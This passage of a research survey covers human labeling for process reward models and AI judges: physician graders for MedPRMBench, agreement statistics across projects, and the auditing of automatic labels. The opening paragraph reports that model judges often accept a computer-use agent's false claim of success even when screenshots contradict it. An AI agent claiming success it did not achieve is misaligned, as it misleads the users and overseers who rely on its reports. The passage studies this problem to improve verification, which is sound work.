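Model judges also had trouble telling whether the agent had finished. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the right verdict on 89.7% of all trajectories but on only 69.7% of a hard subset. Overall, the judges wrongly accepted failures three times as often as they wrongly rejected successes. Removing the agent's written thoughts and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average, while changing which screenshots the judge saw made almost no difference. A judge can therefore accept an agent's false claim of success even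 when the screenshots contain the evidence against it. To avoid this, the human annotators had to count any answer the agent had not obtained or verified on the computer as a failure, even if it was right.

### Physicians as graders

Medical reasoning is also hard to label because most people can't tell whether a clinical step is right. For *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 86 physicians from top-grade Chinese hospitals. Language models had altered sound clinical reasoning to introduce 14 kinds of error, such as an invented test result or a missing safety check. In one example, step 5 contains an invented tumor marker result and two later steps rely on it, but the diagnosis is still right.

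The physicians reviewed 14,982 candidates, and a second physician checked nearly all of the reviews. The team also collected independent labels for 1,000 candidates to measure agreement. The table compares the result with other projects outside mathematics, including *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), in which three people judged whether each action by a computer agent served the user's task.

| Project | What people judged | Raw agreement | Agreement corrected for chance |
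| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *When Actions Go Off-Task* | Whether an action serves the task | Not given | 0.84 |
| *OSReward* | Whether a whole trajectory succeeded | 83.3% | 0.80 |
| Fan, Chen and colleagues | Whether a step is effective, neutral or harmful | 89.1% | 0.77 |
| Zheng, Wang and colleagues | Whether a clinical step is wrong | 84.7% | 0.69 |

The projects measured agreement with different statistics, so small differences between their figures mean little. Two of the projects also made agreement easier. In *When Actions Go Off-Task*, one annotator first removed uninformative actions, such as clicks on empty space. In *AgentProcessBench*, both graders could see official solutions and the same labels from three language models. The final human labels matched each model on only 67% to 72% of steps, so the graders did not simply copy the models, but seeing the same suggestions could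 still have made them agree with each other more often.

People seem to find it harder to agree on process than on outcomes. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) compared an automatic grader with human labels in three settings. Agreement was lower for process than for outcomes in all three, which the paper attributes to process being more subjective to judge.

The team kept the physicians' corrections only if at least two of three language models supported them, and dropped 1,600 candidates whose corrections failed that vote. This catches the physicians' slips but may also discard corrections of mistakes that only a specialist would notice.

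Even so, training on the reviewed data produced a better PRM. In matched comparisons, it caught 6.55 percentage points more of the wrong steps, and its false-alarm rate on sound reasoning was 2.1% instead of 5.6%. This is unusually direct evidence that human work on labels improves a PRM. Some of the gain may come from learning the physicians' standards, since the physicians also reviewed the test data. Zeng's team added 73,829 planted errors to its training data without such a review and saw no significant improvement.

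The PRM still missed about a third of the errors involving safety checks and nearly half of those involving missing prerequisites. When a step is missing, the remaining steps may all be correct, as in a proof that omits a case.

### What people now do

Human step labels are still used in these fields, but they seldom make up most of the training data. People mostly build test sets, audit samples of automatic labels, and correct the labels that models propose.

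Test sets get the most careful human work. Most of the annotators who graded olympiad proofs for Pandit and colleagues had advanced graduate training in mathematics. *AgentProcessBench* required annotators to have a computer science degree, a year's experience with language models and a passing score on a test. Training data for the same kind of task may involve no new human labels. *OSReward* used human labels only for its test trajectories, and built a training set of nearly 100,000 judgments by keeping trajectories on which strong model judges agreed.

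Auditing takes much less time than labeling everything by hand. For *ProofVerifier* (2026), which trains models to judge whole proofs, four undergraduates took about 90 hours to label 864 proofs. At that rate, 20,000 proofs would take roughly 2,100 hours. The team instead spent under 100 hours auditing parts of its automatically labeled training set.

An audit underestimates the error rate when the auditor misses mistakes. If 20% of the labels are wrong and the auditor notices half of those, the measured error rate will be 10%. An audit also leaves mistakes outside the sample in the training data. Reviewing and correcting every label avoids this, but the reviewer can still miss mistakes.

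For this reason, some projects tell graders how to treat a model's suggestions and their own doubts. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) shows its proof graders a model's assessment and its guess at the first wrong step, but tells them not to trust either by default. Graders must also treat plausible but unsupported claims conservatively and note them explicitly. This rule suits proofs, because the author could have supplied the missing argument. It is harder to apply to a physician's judgment or an agent's first guess at where to search, which may be sensible even when no proof is available.
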